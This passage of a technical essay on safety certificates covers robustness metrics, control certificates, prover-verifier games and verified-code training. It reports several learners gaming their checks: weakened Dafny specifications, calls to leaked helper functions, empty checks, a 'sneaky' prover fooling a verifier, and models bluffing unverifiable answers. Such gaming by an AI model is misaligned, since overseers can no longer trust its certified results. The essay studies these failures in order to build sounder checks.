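Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, showed that altered CIFAR-10 images can receive wrong answers with larger certified radii, on average, than the originals. The certificates were valid, because the classifier would have given the same wrong answer to all nearby images. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of certified robustness, warns that users may expect more security from a "guaranteed" classifier than the guarantee provides.

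A large radius can also force the classifier to make mistakes. If a small change turns a 3 into a 5, a classifier that must give the same answer to both images will get one of them wrong. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues tested this on a classifier of handwritten digits with a different kind of certificate. For 87% of test images, the certificate guaranteed that the classifier would still answer with the original digit even if every pixel changed by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

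Tramèr and colleagues altered digits within this limit so that people would read them differently. The classifier agreed with people on 60% of the images altered by a program and only 12% of those altered by hand. The original certificates were still true, but they guaranteed an answer that people no longer considered right. Because the researchers designed these images to expose the problem, the percentages do not measure how often it would occur in ordinary use.

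Changes made by hand altered how people read the digit in 26% of cases when the size of the change was limited to 0.3, and in 88% when the limit was 0.4. A better measure of distance could help in principle, by placing every image of a 3 closer to other 3s than to any 5. But Tramèr and colleagues prove that building such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly.

### Volume has similar problems in control

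This comparison with control is analysis rather than an experimental result. The volume of a certified region weights all states equally, including states the system will never visit. Average certified radius at least uses realistic test inputs.

The one-dimensional system from the earlier sections is safe for |x| ≤ 2. One policy could have a valid certificate for 0.4 ≤ x ≤ 2, and another for |x| ≤ 0.5. The first region has length 1.6 and the second has length 1. If the system always starts between −0.3 and 0.3, the first certificate covers none of its starting states and the second covers all of them, but a reward based on length is higher for the first policy.

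Volume also exaggerates growth when the state has many dimensions. A region that becomes 10% wider in each of twelve dimensions has 3.1 times its original volume. The six-dimensional quadrotor region of Li, Zhong and colleagues has 150,000 times the volume of the earlier one, but it would be only about 7.3 times as wide if it had grown equally in every direction. That is still a large improvement, but the volume alone doesn't show whether the region extends towards the states the quadrotor needs.

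Volume also does not measure how severe the failures outside the region are. A robot might exceed a speed limit by 1% from one uncovered state and hit a person from another, but covering either state adds the same amount to the volume. A learner could therefore gain more by certifying a large, harmless part of the state space than a small, dangerous one.

CRABS avoids part of the problem by certifying states near its own trajectories. Weighting states by how often the system visits them would have a similar effect, but it could give too little weight to emergencies. A gust of wind can push a drone into a state it has never visited, and a certificate may be most useful there. A better weighting would combine the probability of reaching a state with the harm from a failure, and engineers would need to choose both before training.

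### Reporting the whole distribution

Sun and colleagues recommend replacing the average with the whole distribution of p, measured with a large N such as 100,000. For each value between 0.5 and 1, the distribution gives the share of test inputs whose p is at least that high. If two classifiers use the same σ and one has a higher share at every value, that one is better, whatever the number of copies.

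The distribution works as a replacement only if p is the probability of the correct answer. Sun and colleagues' formal definition uses the most common answer instead, which would give a constant classifier a perfect p of 1 on every input. Their abstract and examples use the correct answer, and this version reveals the constant classifier's failure, since in the two-class example p is 1 on half of the inputs and 0 on the other half.

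Anyone can use the distribution to predict results for a different N without running the network again. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) explains that certified accuracy at a radius r is the share of inputs with p above a cutoff, which is Φ(r/σ) if p is known exactly. For r = 0.5 and σ = 1, the cutoff is 0.69. With N = 100 noisy copies and α = 0.01, sampling error raises it to 0.81. Sun and colleagues' classifier has a p of at least 0.81 on 31.6% of inputs, so they expect a certified accuracy of 31.6%.

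The distribution of certified radii often doesn't show which classifier is better. At σ = 0.5, Sun and colleagues' classifier has the highest average certified radius but certifies the lowest share of inputs at every cutoff below 0.75. Even the constant classifier is not worse at every cutoff than the one that is right on 90% of noisy copies, because it has more inputs with p above 0.9. The distribution shows that the constant classifier fails on half the inputs, but the reader has to decide how much that matters.

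Values of p at different noise levels are not directly comparable, since p = 0.9 gives a larger radius under strong noise than under weak noise. Sun and colleagues therefore suggest reporting, for a fixed N and α, the best certified accuracy at each radius across all noise levels. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports results at each radius and lets the noise level depend on the input. A second smoothed classifier selects the noise level and has its own certified radius, within which the selection stays the same. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii.

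In one experiment, this system chose between a classifier specialized for small radii and the record-setting one from the earlier study, which it used for large radii. Neglecting hard inputs is less of a problem when another classifier can handle them, but the choice still involves compromises. On CIFAR-10, the system's main version had an ordinary accuracy of 70.5%. A classifier that always used σ = 0.25 reached 86.6%, but it could certify nothing at radius 1.

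Researchers can also report how much a method certifies separately from how good the certified answers are. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) does this for a system that predicts angles. The average error of its certified predictions was 3.90° at a radius of 0.15 and 1.94° at 0.25, but at 0.25 it certified only 5% of the data. The lower error alone would have made the larger radius look better. *CertMoE* (2026) still lists average certified radius as a standard measure, but for its language models it reports the share of inputs certified and how often attacks break the certificates.

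The distribution of p combines all classes, so researchers would also have to plot it for each class to see that most of the failures are cats. It cannot be used to identify cases where a small change alters the correct answer. It also cannot serve directly as a training reward, which has to be a single number. A reward for certified accuracy at radius 0.5, for example, would not increase once an input passed that radius, but it also would not increase for progress on hard inputs that still fell short of it.

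## Certifiers trained together with the learner

The certifiers in the earlier sections stayed fixed while the learner changed. Co-training also adjusts the certificate or the certifier, and the risk depends on which. A fixed, sound certifier that checks a trained certificate still rejects false claims. If the certifier itself is trained, however, training has to make it sound and can also make it unsound.

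### A trained certificate with a fixed certifier

When a method such as CRABS trains a policy and a certificate together, both can drift towards errors that the method's search for violations misses. This does no harm if a sound certifier checks the final pair, because soundness guarantees that any pair the certifier accepts is valid, however training produced it.

The one-dimensional system from the earlier sections is safe for |x| ≤ 2. Suppose co-training settles on the region |x| ≤ 3 because it searched only up to |x| = 2.5. A sound certifier rejects this region because x = 3 leads to 3.5, outside the region, even under full control. The engineers have wasted a training run, but the certified region has not falsely grown.

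The certifier has to run on the final system. Suppose it certifies |x| ≤ 2 for a policy that uses full control, and further training then teaches the policy to save energy by using at most half of that control. The policy is now safe only for |x| ≤ 1, but the old certificate still covers |x| ≤ 2. Junnarkar and colleagues avoid this by certifying only after training has ended.

The number of attempts also matters if the certifier is sound only with high probability. If each false claim has a 0.1% chance of passing, a training process that submits 1,000 false claims has a 63% chance that at least one passes. A certifier that accepts only valid proofs does not have this problem.

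### Why train the certifier at all

Some tasks have no formal specification to check against. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) give the example of a program that must do what a paragraph of ordinary English asks for. A weak but trusted system has to judge the work of a stronger, untrusted one, and Hammond and Adam-Day suspect that this will scale only if the weak system learns how to check.

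A certifier can become unreliable because it learns from the cases it receives. If the learner currently makes only true claims, a certifier that accepts everything has a perfect record, and nothing in the training data favours a more careful rule. If training later rewards the learner for acceptance, that certifier will pass any false claim, so neither its certificate nor its complete agreement with the learner is evidence that a claim is true.

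Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, worked out when training a certifier together with a learner makes the certifier reliable. In their game, a prover receives a case x and sends a message z to the certifier, which uses x and z to estimate the probability that the answer to a yes-or-no question about x is "yes". The certifier is too weak to answer the question alone, but it may be able to check a helpful message.

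In one experiment, the input x is a 10-by-10 image containing a small plus sign in one of two colours, and the prover always claims that the plus is blue. The certifier can look at only part of the image, so it relies on the prover's message to choose where to look.

The prover always argues for "yes", and the losses are:

certifier's loss = average of −log(probability given to the correct answer)

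prover's loss = average of −log(probability given to "yes")

The prover gains from every acceptance, correct or not, just as a learner rewarded for the size of its certified region gains from every accepted state. The prover and verifier both gain from a "yes" verdict when "yes" is the correct answer, but their interests conflict when the correct answer is "no".

### Who commits first

At an equilibrium, neither player can lower its loss by changing its own strategy. A player that commits first chooses its strategy knowing that the other will pick the best response. Anil and colleagues compared eight versions of the game, which differ in who commits first and in when the players learn the particular case and its correct answer. A good protocol here is complete (some prover can get every true claim accepted) and sound (no prover can get a false claim accepted).

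| Order of events | Is every good protocol an equilibrium? | Is every equilibrium a good protocol? | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certifier, prover, case | Yes | Yes | None |
| Certifier, case, prover | Yes | Yes | None |
| Both players at once, then case | Yes | No | Coordination problem |
| Prover, certifier, case | No | No | Flood-the-zone |
| Any of the four orders in which the case comes before the certifier commits | No | No | Trivial verifier |

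A small game from their proofs shows all three failures. The case x is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the correct answer is "yes" when x is 1. The prover can either send x or always send 2. The certifier sees only the message. In the good protocol, the prover sends x and the certifier accepts only the message 1.

A certifier that learns the value of x before choosing its rule can become a trivial verifier. If x is 1, it can accept everything, and if x is 0, it can reject everything. It is right each time without reading a message, but neither rule can be relied on for the next case.

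Joint training can run into a coordination problem, in which neither the prover nor the certifier can improve alone. Suppose the prover always sends 2, and the certifier ignores the message and outputs "yes" with probability one half. Changing only the prover has no effect on the certifier's output, and changing only the certifier doesn't help because a message that is always 2 carries no information.

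Suppose the prover commits first. If it commits to sending x, the certifier will reject every 0 with certainty, and the prover's loss on those cases is −log(0), which is infinite. If it always sends 2, the certifier can do no better than a probability of one half, and the prover's loss is −log(0.5), or 0.69. The prover therefore does best by always sending 2, which gives the certifier no information. The average chance of acceptance is one half either way, but certain rejection raises a logarithmic loss more than certain acceptance lowers it. If the loss were the probability of rejection, both strategies would give the prover the same average loss.

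### The theorem and its assumptions

Anil and colleagues' central theorem is that, in the two versions of the game where the certifier commits first and the case comes later, a pair of strategies is an equilibrium if and only if it is complete and sound. They also prove that when the prover leads, being at an equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good protocol.

The proof for a leading certifier has two halves. The first shows that neither player can gain by departing from a good protocol, because the certifier's loss is already zero and the prover's true claims already pass, while its false ones never will. The second shows that a certifier with a flawed rule would do better to switch to the perfect one. A flawed rule gives the certifier a loss above zero, either because it blocks some true claim or because it lets some false claim pass, which the prover will find since it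 moves second.

That last step assumes that a perfect rule exists and that the certifier can use it. The certifier's loss must also compare its verdicts with the correct answers. If it compared them with the prover's claims instead, a certifier that accepted everything would have zero loss.

Anil and colleagues' theorem depends on restricting the prover to deterministic messages and the certifier to mixtures of deterministic rules. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that when these restrictions are relaxed, an equilibrium in which the certifier leads is again neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid protocol. A valid protocol may now have a limited probability of error on each case.

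A simple example, not the one in Hammond and Adam-Day's proof, shows how a certifier can have low average loss without being valid. Suppose half of all claims are false. Rule A wrongly accepts each false claim 10% of the time, so it errs on 5% of cases. Rule B errs only on one false claim, which makes up 1% of cases and which it always accepts. Minimizing average error selects rule B, although a prover can exploit it every time that claim comes up. For safety-critical systems, they would ideally minimize the worst-case loss instead.

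### Training need not reach an equilibrium

The theorem describes the points where the players would have no reason to change strategy, but it doesn't show that gradient training reaches them. Anil and colleagues prove convergence only for a larger version of the tiny game, in which the prover can never send 1 when x is 0. This restriction makes proofs impossible to forge, so it builds in most of what one would want a certifier to learn. The players converge to the good protocol when they train at the same time, but when the prover leads, it converges to sending only uninformative messages. When the certifier leads, Anil and colleagues show only that training converges from nearby starting points.

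The experiments updated the players in turn instead of making the certifier lead, because computing how the prover would respond to each change takes a lot of computation. The aim was an equilibrium of the simultaneous game, which could be a bad one. The certifier was then frozen and attacked, either by training the prover further or by optimizing the messages directly. A certifier's accuracy during training does not reliably show that it checks the prover's messages, because it may have learned to recognize some quirk in them instead.

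The table shows the share of false claims that the frozen certifier rejected. It accepted every true claim in all cases.

| Task | Trained with | Against a retrained prover | Against optimized messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number game | Prover that always argues "yes" | 100% | 100% |
| Number game | Cooperative prover | 0% | 0% |
| Coloured plus | Prover that always argues "yes" | 100% | 99% |
| Coloured plus | Cooperative prover | 0% | 0% |

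(Anil and colleagues use both "precision" and "specificity" for these figures. Only specificity, the share of false claims rejected, makes sense of the zeros, since a certifier that accepts everything in a balanced test has a precision of one half.)

The cooperative prover always argued for the correct answer, so its partner never met a false claim during training and accepted all of them afterwards. This is the clearest example of the drift towards agreement and the most useful result in the paper. The near-perfect scores are less reliable. For the coloured plus, performance fluctuated throughout training, and the table reports the best saved version from the best of four runs, chosen by its resistance to the same kind of attack. Anil and colleagues also warn that some false proofs may pass but be hard to find.

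### Language models as prover and certifier

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, applied the idea at OpenAI to grade-school mathematics, using models from the GPT-4 family. The certifier was a small language model and the prover a larger one. In each round, the certifier first learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using a balanced mixture of solutions from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds. The prover then trained against this certifier in two roles. It was rewarded for convincing, correct solutions in the helpful role and for convincing, incorrect ones in the "sneaky" role. Both models restarted from their original weights in every round, so only the certifier's training data changed between rounds.

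To test the certifiers, Kirchner and colleagues trained separate sneaky provers against them for up to 8,000 steps. Size mattered a great deal:

| Certifier's computing power relative to the prover's | Result |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Training was unstable and the provers were weak |
| 1/1,000 | Some attacks still succeeded until round 4 |
| 1/100 | No attack succeeded after the initial round |
| Equal | The certifier did not become more robust in later rounds |

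They suspect that a very small certifier can't check the work at all, while one that resembles the prover makes mistakes the prover can easily predict. They did not rule out badly chosen training settings as the cause.

Another version of the reward put correctness (or, for the sneaky role, incorrectness) ahead of persuasiveness. This matches the theory more closely, but it worked worse. Kirchner and colleagues think the two roles quickly developed different styles, so the certifier could tell them apart without checking any mathematics.

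People also judged some of the solutions, with 45 seconds for each. Over the rounds, their accuracy rose on the helpful prover's solutions and fell on the sneaky prover's, though the drop comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

All of this depended on known answers, which supplied the certifier's training targets, balanced its data and helped determine the prover's reward. One variant rewarded the prover only for the certifier's score. Kirchner and colleagues ended each round once fewer than 20% of the prover's solutions were correct. The next certifier learned from those failures and generally took longer to fool, but this training still required knowing which solutions were wrong. Kirchner and colleagues say their method is less relevant where correct answers are hard to collect, and they leave training without such answers to future work.

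The prover also solved fewer problems, about 60% compared with 80% for one trained only to be correct, according to *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026). When Kim and Lee reran the experiment with smaller language models, the gap was wider, at 22.3% compared with 57.0%. They removed the gap by dividing the work between a solver and a translator. The solver learns to find correct answers and then stays fixed. The translator learns to rewrite the solver's solutions in a form that the certifier can check, without changing the answers. The translator's outputs were correct 56.9% of the time.

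This division is also attractive for certified regions, because a fixed learner cannot become less safe to look safer. But it doesn't guarantee that the certifier is sound. Kim and Lee still trained their certifier on known answers, and they penalized the translator for being convincing when the solver was wrong. They ran no tests with people. They also mention that the provers in their rerun could not reason before writing a proof, which may explain part of the gap.

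### An information barrier between two agents

Agreement can also come from shared information, without joint training. In *CUA-GYM*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) generated 32,112 practice tasks for AI agents that operate computers. One agent, the Generator, writes scripts that create each task's starting state and an example of its finished state. Another, the Discriminator, writes the program that scores the result.

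In early prototypes, the Discriminator could read the Generator's scripts, and it wrote checks that verified nothing useful. One program set a variable called "chart_verified" to true and then awarded half a point because the variable was true. Another awarded points if a file existed, so an agent could earn them with an empty file.

The Discriminator now runs in a separate process with no access to those scripts. It receives the task description and background notes, and can inspect the two states but can't see how the Generator produced them. Wang and colleagues accept a task only if both of the Generator's scripts run, the finished state scores 1, the starting state scores 0, and the scoring program contains no pattern from a forbidden list, which includes both tricks above.

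The two scores alone would not be enough. A program that only checks whether a file exists can give 0 to a starting state without the file and 1 to a finished state with it, but it would also accept an empty file. Training explores the states in between, which neither agent has written down.

Separating the Discriminator from the Generator can catch mistakes. In one spreadsheet task, the Generator copied the pessimistic figures into the optimistic scenario. The Discriminator derived the right figures from the task description, so the "finished" state scored only 0.65, and the Generator corrected it in the next round. A check based on the Generator's script could have repeated the error.

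These are examples from development, so they don't show how often empty checks occurred or how much of the improvement came from the barrier rather than the list of forbidden patterns. Wang and colleagues say that the two measures reduce the problem but don't formally eliminate it. Both agents also read the same file of advice for each application, which includes templates for the Generator's scripts and for the scoring program. An error in that file would reach both agents, much as the shared-library bug described in an earlier section gave two certifiers the same wrong answers. After the two agents agree, other language models therefore vote on each task, and a separate agent attempts it.

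### What to keep outside the joint training

Engineers should freeze the certifier's rule before the learner's last round of optimization and apply that same rule afterward. If the certifier keeps adapting until the end, nobody has tested its final rule against a learner that was free to exploit it. If an attack on the frozen certifier succeeds, more training may repair the flaw, but the repaired certifier needs to be tested against a new attack. Choosing the version that best survives one kind of attack, as in the coloured-plus experiment, overstates the certifier's resistance.

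A trained certifier is safest as an addition to a fixed one. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) describes such a method for language models, in which a co-trained discriminator network affects the reward only after an output passes a separate fixed check. The method therefore cannot accept an output that the fixed check rejects, whatever the discriminator learns. However, when networks are trained against each other, one tends to lose its ability to detect old tricks as it learns to detect new ones. To counter this, the method keeps old outputs in the training data, as Kirchner and colleagues did with their earlier provers.

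If a controller has a known specification and a trustworthy dynamics model, a fixed certifier can do all the certification, so there is little reason to use a trained one to determine what enters the certified region.

A trained certifier can only be as good as the labels it learns from, and these must not come from the learner or from the certifier's own past decisions. Correct labels are harder to get for controllers than for school mathematics, because safety means never failing and a simulation has to stop. In the one-dimensional system, a start at x = 2.1 leads to a violation at the ninth step even under full control. Simulations of eight steps would label that state safe, and a certifier that learned those labels perfectly would accept it. A learner could then enlarge its certified region by delaying violations until after the eighth step, without preventing them.

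## Specifications and claims supplied by the learner

A certifier can only check the claim it receives. If the learner writes part of that claim, the learner can earn a certificate by claiming less. The best evidence for this comes from language models that write programs together with proofs of correctness. Their certified set consists of the tasks that the certifier marks as verified. This set is analogous to a region of states, because each verified task adds to the total however little its specification requires, just as each certified state adds to the size of a region.

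### A specification that anything satisfies

In Dafny, the proof-checking programming language mentioned earlier, a specification has two main parts. A precondition ("requires") limits the inputs, and a postcondition ("ensures") states what must be true of the output. The following program should return the largest number in a list:

```
method Largest(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
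  ensures true
{ m := 0; }
```

It returns 0 for every list. Dafny still accepts it, because the only thing to prove is that "true" holds when the program ends. The certifier has made no mistake, since the claim it accepted is true. With P for the precondition and Q for the postcondition, it proves that

for every input x, if P(x) holds, then Q(x, the program's output on x) holds.

A learner can weaken the postcondition Q until every output satisfies it, or narrow the precondition P until it excludes the difficult inputs. If P is "false", it excludes every input, and Dafny would accept even the postcondition m > m.

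Most weak specifications are harder to spot. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a postcondition that m, the result of Largest, is at least as large as every number in the list. For the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, the largest number satisfies this, but so does 100. The weakness also affects programs that call Largest. Dafny checks them against the specification of Largest, not its code, so it could not prove that the result is in the list.

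### Weak specifications in the training tasks

A learner can exploit a weak specification that it did not write. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to complete Dafny programs. The specifications came with the tasks, and a program received no reward if it changed them or switched off the proof check. Average reward on 265 held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581. Programs that compiled but failed verification received partial credit, so these figures are not the share of tasks solved.

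Tan then read the learner's answers to five of the held-out tasks and found three patterns, which the thesis calls specification hacking:

- **Trivial specifications.** One task, about packing cowbells, required only that the result not be negative. The learner returned 0.
- **Leaked solutions.** A task about farm area required the result to equal a helper function that was already in the file and computed the answer. The learner called the helper.
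- **Programs that merely compile.** The learner settled on templates that earned the partial credit without a proof.

The trivial specification led to a wrong program with a valid certificate, which corresponds to false growth. The leaked solution led to a correct program, but its certificate is no evidence that the learner could have written the program without help.

Five tasks are too few to estimate how common each pattern was, and the thesis gives no frequencies. Tan concludes that the verifier reward had optimized the formal objective exactly as given, and that the objective itself was wrong.

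Tan next used another language model to rate 2,334 tasks for difficulty, leaks and faithfulness to the intended problem, and kept 1,149 of them. In a new run on these tasks, the held-out reward peaked at 0.247 and ended at 0.097. The difference between the two runs does not show how much of the earlier reward came from weak specifications, because the filter also removed the easiest tasks and the answer format had changed.

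Removing weak specifications also makes training harder, because the learner gains nothing from a task when its sampled answers all succeed or all fail. If each of eight answers succeeds with probability p, the chance of a mixed result is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸, which is 94% for p = 0.3 but 8% for p = 0.01. Engineers who want fast progress therefore have a reason to keep easy tasks, including those that are easy because their specifications require almost nothing.

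### Learners that write their own specifications

In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) measured what happens when the learner writes the specification itself. They gave language models working Dafny programs without annotations and asked for preconditions, postconditions and the hints the proof needs. One version of the reward was for code that compiled and verified. Another added a reward if the specification was at least as strong as a reference. To pass this check, the new precondition has to allow every input that the reference allows, and the new postcondition has to imply the reference's postcondition on those inputs. Dafny can check both conditions.

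| Parameters | Training | Verified | Passed the strength check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | Imitation only | 33.6% | 18.0% |
| 0.5 billion | Reward for verification | 92.8% | 20.7% |
| 0.5 billion | Reward for verification and strength | 65.8% | 30.1% |
| 14 billion | Imitation only | 62.9% | 34.2% |
| 14 billion | Reward for verification | 92.6% | 37.3% |
| 14 billion | Reward for verification and strength | 85.9% | 55.3% |

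Rewarding the smaller model for verification alone raised its verified share by 59 percentage points, but raised the share that passed the strength check by less than 3. Some of the new specifications were absurd, such as the postconditions 123 > 122 and "abc" = "abc" for a program that sets up a game board.

Trivial specifications are a small part of the problem once strength is rewarded. Yan and colleagues examined 115 failures of a 3-billion-parameter model they had trained with the strength reward. Four specifications were trivial, 60 were meaningful but too weak, and Dafny could not verify the other 51. A filter for trivial specifications would have missed most of the weak ones.

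Readers can easily misjudge a specification. Yan and colleagues present one learned specification, for a program that finds a princess on a grid, as strictly stronger than the reference. As printed, however, the learned specification does not constrain a result in which exactly one coordinate is −1, and the reference forbids such a result.

### Measuring what a specification rules out

The strength check depends on the quality of the reference, and in *Re:Form* another language model had written the references. Huang and colleagues therefore replaced the comparison with tests. They run the original program on an input and replace its output with a wrong one, which a good specification should reject for that input. For the program that returns the largest number, their tests include the wrong outputs 14, 100 and 3 for the list [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], and 99 for an empty list, where the program returns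 −1.

A specification that covers only non-empty lists and requires m to be at least as large as every element rejects one of these four tests, the output 3. Also requiring m to be in the list raises the score to three out of four. The specification still doesn't reject the last test because it excludes empty lists and so allows any output for them. The score therefore falls if the learner weakens the postcondition or narrows the precondition.

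The SpecRL reward adds up four parts:

| Achievement | Reward |
|---|---|
| The output contains usable Dafny code | 0.05 |
| The code compiles | 0.15 |
| The certifier accepts it | 0.30 |
| The specification rejects altered outputs | 0.50 × share rejected |

The total reward is zero if the learner adds an assumption, alters the program or writes a vacuous statement such as "ensures true" or "requires false". Without the rule on vacuous statements, a vacuous specification would earn 0.50 for verifying, more than the 0.20 for a serious attempt that narrowly failed verification.

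Huang and colleagues removed parts of the reward to measure their effects, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model and a set of long programs it had not trained on.

| Training | Verified | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 1.72% | 17.80% |
| Full reward | 4.42% | 22.24% |
| Without the test score | Below 4.42% | 19.11% |
| Without the reward for verification | Below 1.72% | 29.42% |

The last row shows why tests can't replace the certifier. A specification can reject every altered output just by being too strict. For example, the postcondition "false" rejects every output, including the correct ones. The certifier rules this out by requiring the real program to satisfy the specification. Huang and colleagues did not test the zero-reward rules separately, so each rule's contribution is unknown.

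In a model with 7 billion parameters, the full reward raised the test score from 18.15% to 24.30%, while a reward based on the strength check left it at 17.58%. For example, one program searches a list for a named item. Its reference specification requires only that the item be in the list if the program reports finding it, so a program that always reports "not found" would satisfy it. The learner trained with the strength check added a condition for the first position in the list. This was enough to beat the reference and earn the maximum reward, although the resulting specification rejected only five of eight altered outputs. The learner trained with the test score wrote a specification that covered every position and rejected all eight.

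A specification that rejects every test is not necessarily tight, because each program has only about a dozen tests. More importantly, the tests treat whatever the program does as correct. If the program has a bug, a specification that describes the bug exactly gets a perfect score. The method measures how fully a specification describes a program, and someone still has to decide whether the program should behave that way.

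### Fixing the specification in advance

The alternative is to give the learner a specification that it cannot change. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists three ways a learner can "change the question": weaken a postcondition, strengthen a precondition or insert an assumption. Their audit extracts the specification from each submitted program and compares it clause by clause with the original. It also searches for commands that make the certifier accept something without proof.

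An audit failure outweighs the certifier's approval. A verified program with the original specification scores between 2 and 3, and an honest partial proof scores between 0 and 1. A program that verifies with an altered specification scores at most 0. One that assumes what it should prove scores at most −2, less than the −1.5 for submitting nothing.

Partial credit needed similar protection, so Ma and colleagues count the statements to prove before the learner starts. This prevents the learner from raising its score by adding easy statements of its own.

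Before training, between 10% and 45% of submissions failed the audit, depending on the size of the language model. The reward had not yet had any effect, so these failures probably reflect carelessness more than learned gaming. After training, the rate was near zero for the largest model on one benchmark and 0.4% on a set of tasks from real software projects. In one episode, the learner worked out that no program could meet the specification and inserted an assumption to close the gap. The certifier accepted the result, but the audit rejected it. In its next message, the learner considered whether a differently worded assumption would pass.

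Searching for forbidden commands depends on having a complete list of them, as Ma and colleagues point out. Comparing specifications does not, but neither method checks whether the original specification was right. In one experiment, the learner had to repair real software and verify a separate program that described the repaired behaviour. At best, 88.1% of the descriptions passed verification, but only 72.5% of the repairs passed the projects' own tests.

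### Rewards for claims without a certificate

Some reward schemes also reward claims that nobody can check. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, asked language models whether a Python function was correct. A model could answer "buggy" and give an input on which the function fails, which a program can confirm, or it could answer "correct", which tests cannot prove. It received a reward of r for a working counterexample and b for answering "correct", whether or not the function was correct.

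If the function is buggy, the answer "correct" is a bluff that always earns b. An honest attempt earns r only if the counterexample works. If that happens with probability p, the attempt earns pr on average. To a first approximation, training therefore favours honesty when

p·r / b > 1.

A learner that is better at producing certificates therefore has less reason to bluff. With r = 1 and b = 0.7, a learner earns more by bluffing if its counterexamples work 60% of the time, and more by trying if they work 80% of the time.

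Bottman and Oblomkov confirmed this with logic puzzles about whether a conclusion follows from given facts and rules. A proof certifies "yes", and a list of everything that does follow certifies "no". The reward also gave b for an unproved "yes". At the same ratio of r to b, they compared a model that produced valid certificates 66% of the time with a version that extra training had raised to 77%. All three runs with the more successful version finished at least 60% honest, while none of the three with the original did. The higher success rate may not be the only reason, because the extra training had also weakened something else that encouraged bluffing.

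This second push comes from the cases where the unchecked answer is right. Each time a learner earns a reward for calling a working function "correct", it becomes more likely to say "correct" about buggy functions too. Bottman and Oblomkov add a term κ for this effect, so that a training step increases honesty when

p̃·r / b > 1 + κ,

where p̃ is the success rate weighted towards cases on which the learner still gives both answers. κ shrinks as the learner settles on the right answer for the working functions. A run slightly above the simple threshold can therefore drift towards bluffing and then recover. In puzzle runs with pr/b at 1.07 or 1.25, honesty fell from 99% to between 84% and 94%, then rose to at least 94%.

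Below the threshold, the outcome depends on whether the learner's certificates improve before it stops attempting them. An experiment tested this by comparing the real checker with a lottery that rewarded honest answers at random, with a probability equal to the learner's initial success rate. Both gave the same average reward at the start, but only the checker rewarded improvement. In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, all nine lottery runs collapsed into bluffing, while five of the checker runs stayed honest or recovered and two ended in between.

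Raising r does not always help. At pr/b = 3, two code models recognized only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct, down from 80% and 74% before training. In the puzzles, starting with a high reward and cutting it after the success rate had risen worked better. The simplest remedy is to reward only valid certificates. Honesty stayed between 90% and 99.5% in puzzle runs with that reward, but this approach requires a certificate for every possible answer. These experiments used small models (at most 3.8 billion parameters), and many of the measured thresholds rest on one or two runs.

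### Redrawing the problem in control

Applying these results to controllers is an inference, because all the experiments involved language models. A controller's specification includes the unsafe set, the range of disturbances and the states from which the system may start. If a learner or designer can adjust these to enlarge the certified region, the region can include states that are unsafe in practice, even if the certifier is sound and the equations of motion are correct.

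The control equivalent of "ensures true" is an empty unsafe set. The barrier function h(x) = 1 then satisfies every condition, and the certified region is the whole state space. Smaller changes to the specification are harder to notice. Some examples use the one-dimensional system from the earlier sections, x(t+1) = 1.5·x(t) + u with |u| ≤ 1. One adds an unpredictable push of at most d at each step, which reduces the safe region to |x| ≤ 2·(1 − d). Another assumes that a certificate has to cover every starting state.

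| Real condition | Condition in the specification | Certified up to | Truly safe up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| States beyond 1 are unsafe | States beyond 3 are unsafe | 1 → 2 | 1 |
| Pushes reach 0.4 | Pushes reach 0.1 | 1.2 → 1.8 | 1.2 |
| The system starts anywhere up to 3 | The system starts anywhere up to 2 | None → 2 | 2 |

The first change corresponds to a weaker postcondition and the other two to a stronger precondition. In the second row, a system that starts at x = 1.8 can exceed the original limit of 5 at the fifth step, even under full control. In the third row, every certified state is safe, but the certificate no longer covers some of the system's real starting states.

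Narrowing a specification is sometimes legitimate. Engineers can certify a drone only for light winds if they also have a rule that keeps it on the ground in strong ones. Without that rule, the narrower range doesn't reflect how the drone operates and is only an assumption that makes the proof easier.

An audit like that of Ma and colleagues would be easy to apply here. Someone other than the learner would set the three conditions before training, and a program would compare them with those in the final certificate. Engineers could also borrow the idea behind SpecRL's tests by keeping a list of crashes and near misses and checking that the specification counts each as a failure. Neither step would reveal a danger that nobody had thought of or recorded.

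A learner in control could also be rewarded for uncertified claims. Suppose the reward is r for a certified region and b for a region where an attack has merely found no violation. Proofs get harder as the number of state dimensions grows, so the probability p of finding one falls. A value of b that is harmless for a pendulum could then lead a learner to stop seeking proofs for a quadrotor.

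## Independent checking of certificates

A second check can catch an error only if it doesn't make the same error. When alpha-beta-CROWN and NeuralSAT accepted the same hidden counterexamples, their agreement was weak evidence of correctness because both relied on the same faulty library. A learner and the check on its certificate can share code, a dynamics model, data or a training signal, and their developers can share an employer. Separating one of these doesn't prevent errors that come from the others.

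| Kept separate | False growth this can block | False growth this leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Programming errors in the certifier | Errors in the dynamics model or the specification |
| Dynamics model | Errors that only one of two dynamics models makes | Errors that both make, certifier errors, a wrong specification |
| Data | Dynamics models that engineers chose because they gave large regions | Faulty sensors, states that nobody measured |
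| Training signal | Errors that the learner moves towards because they pay | Errors that exist whatever the reward |
| Employer | Lenient specifications and measures that someone chose to get a good result | Honest technical mistakes |

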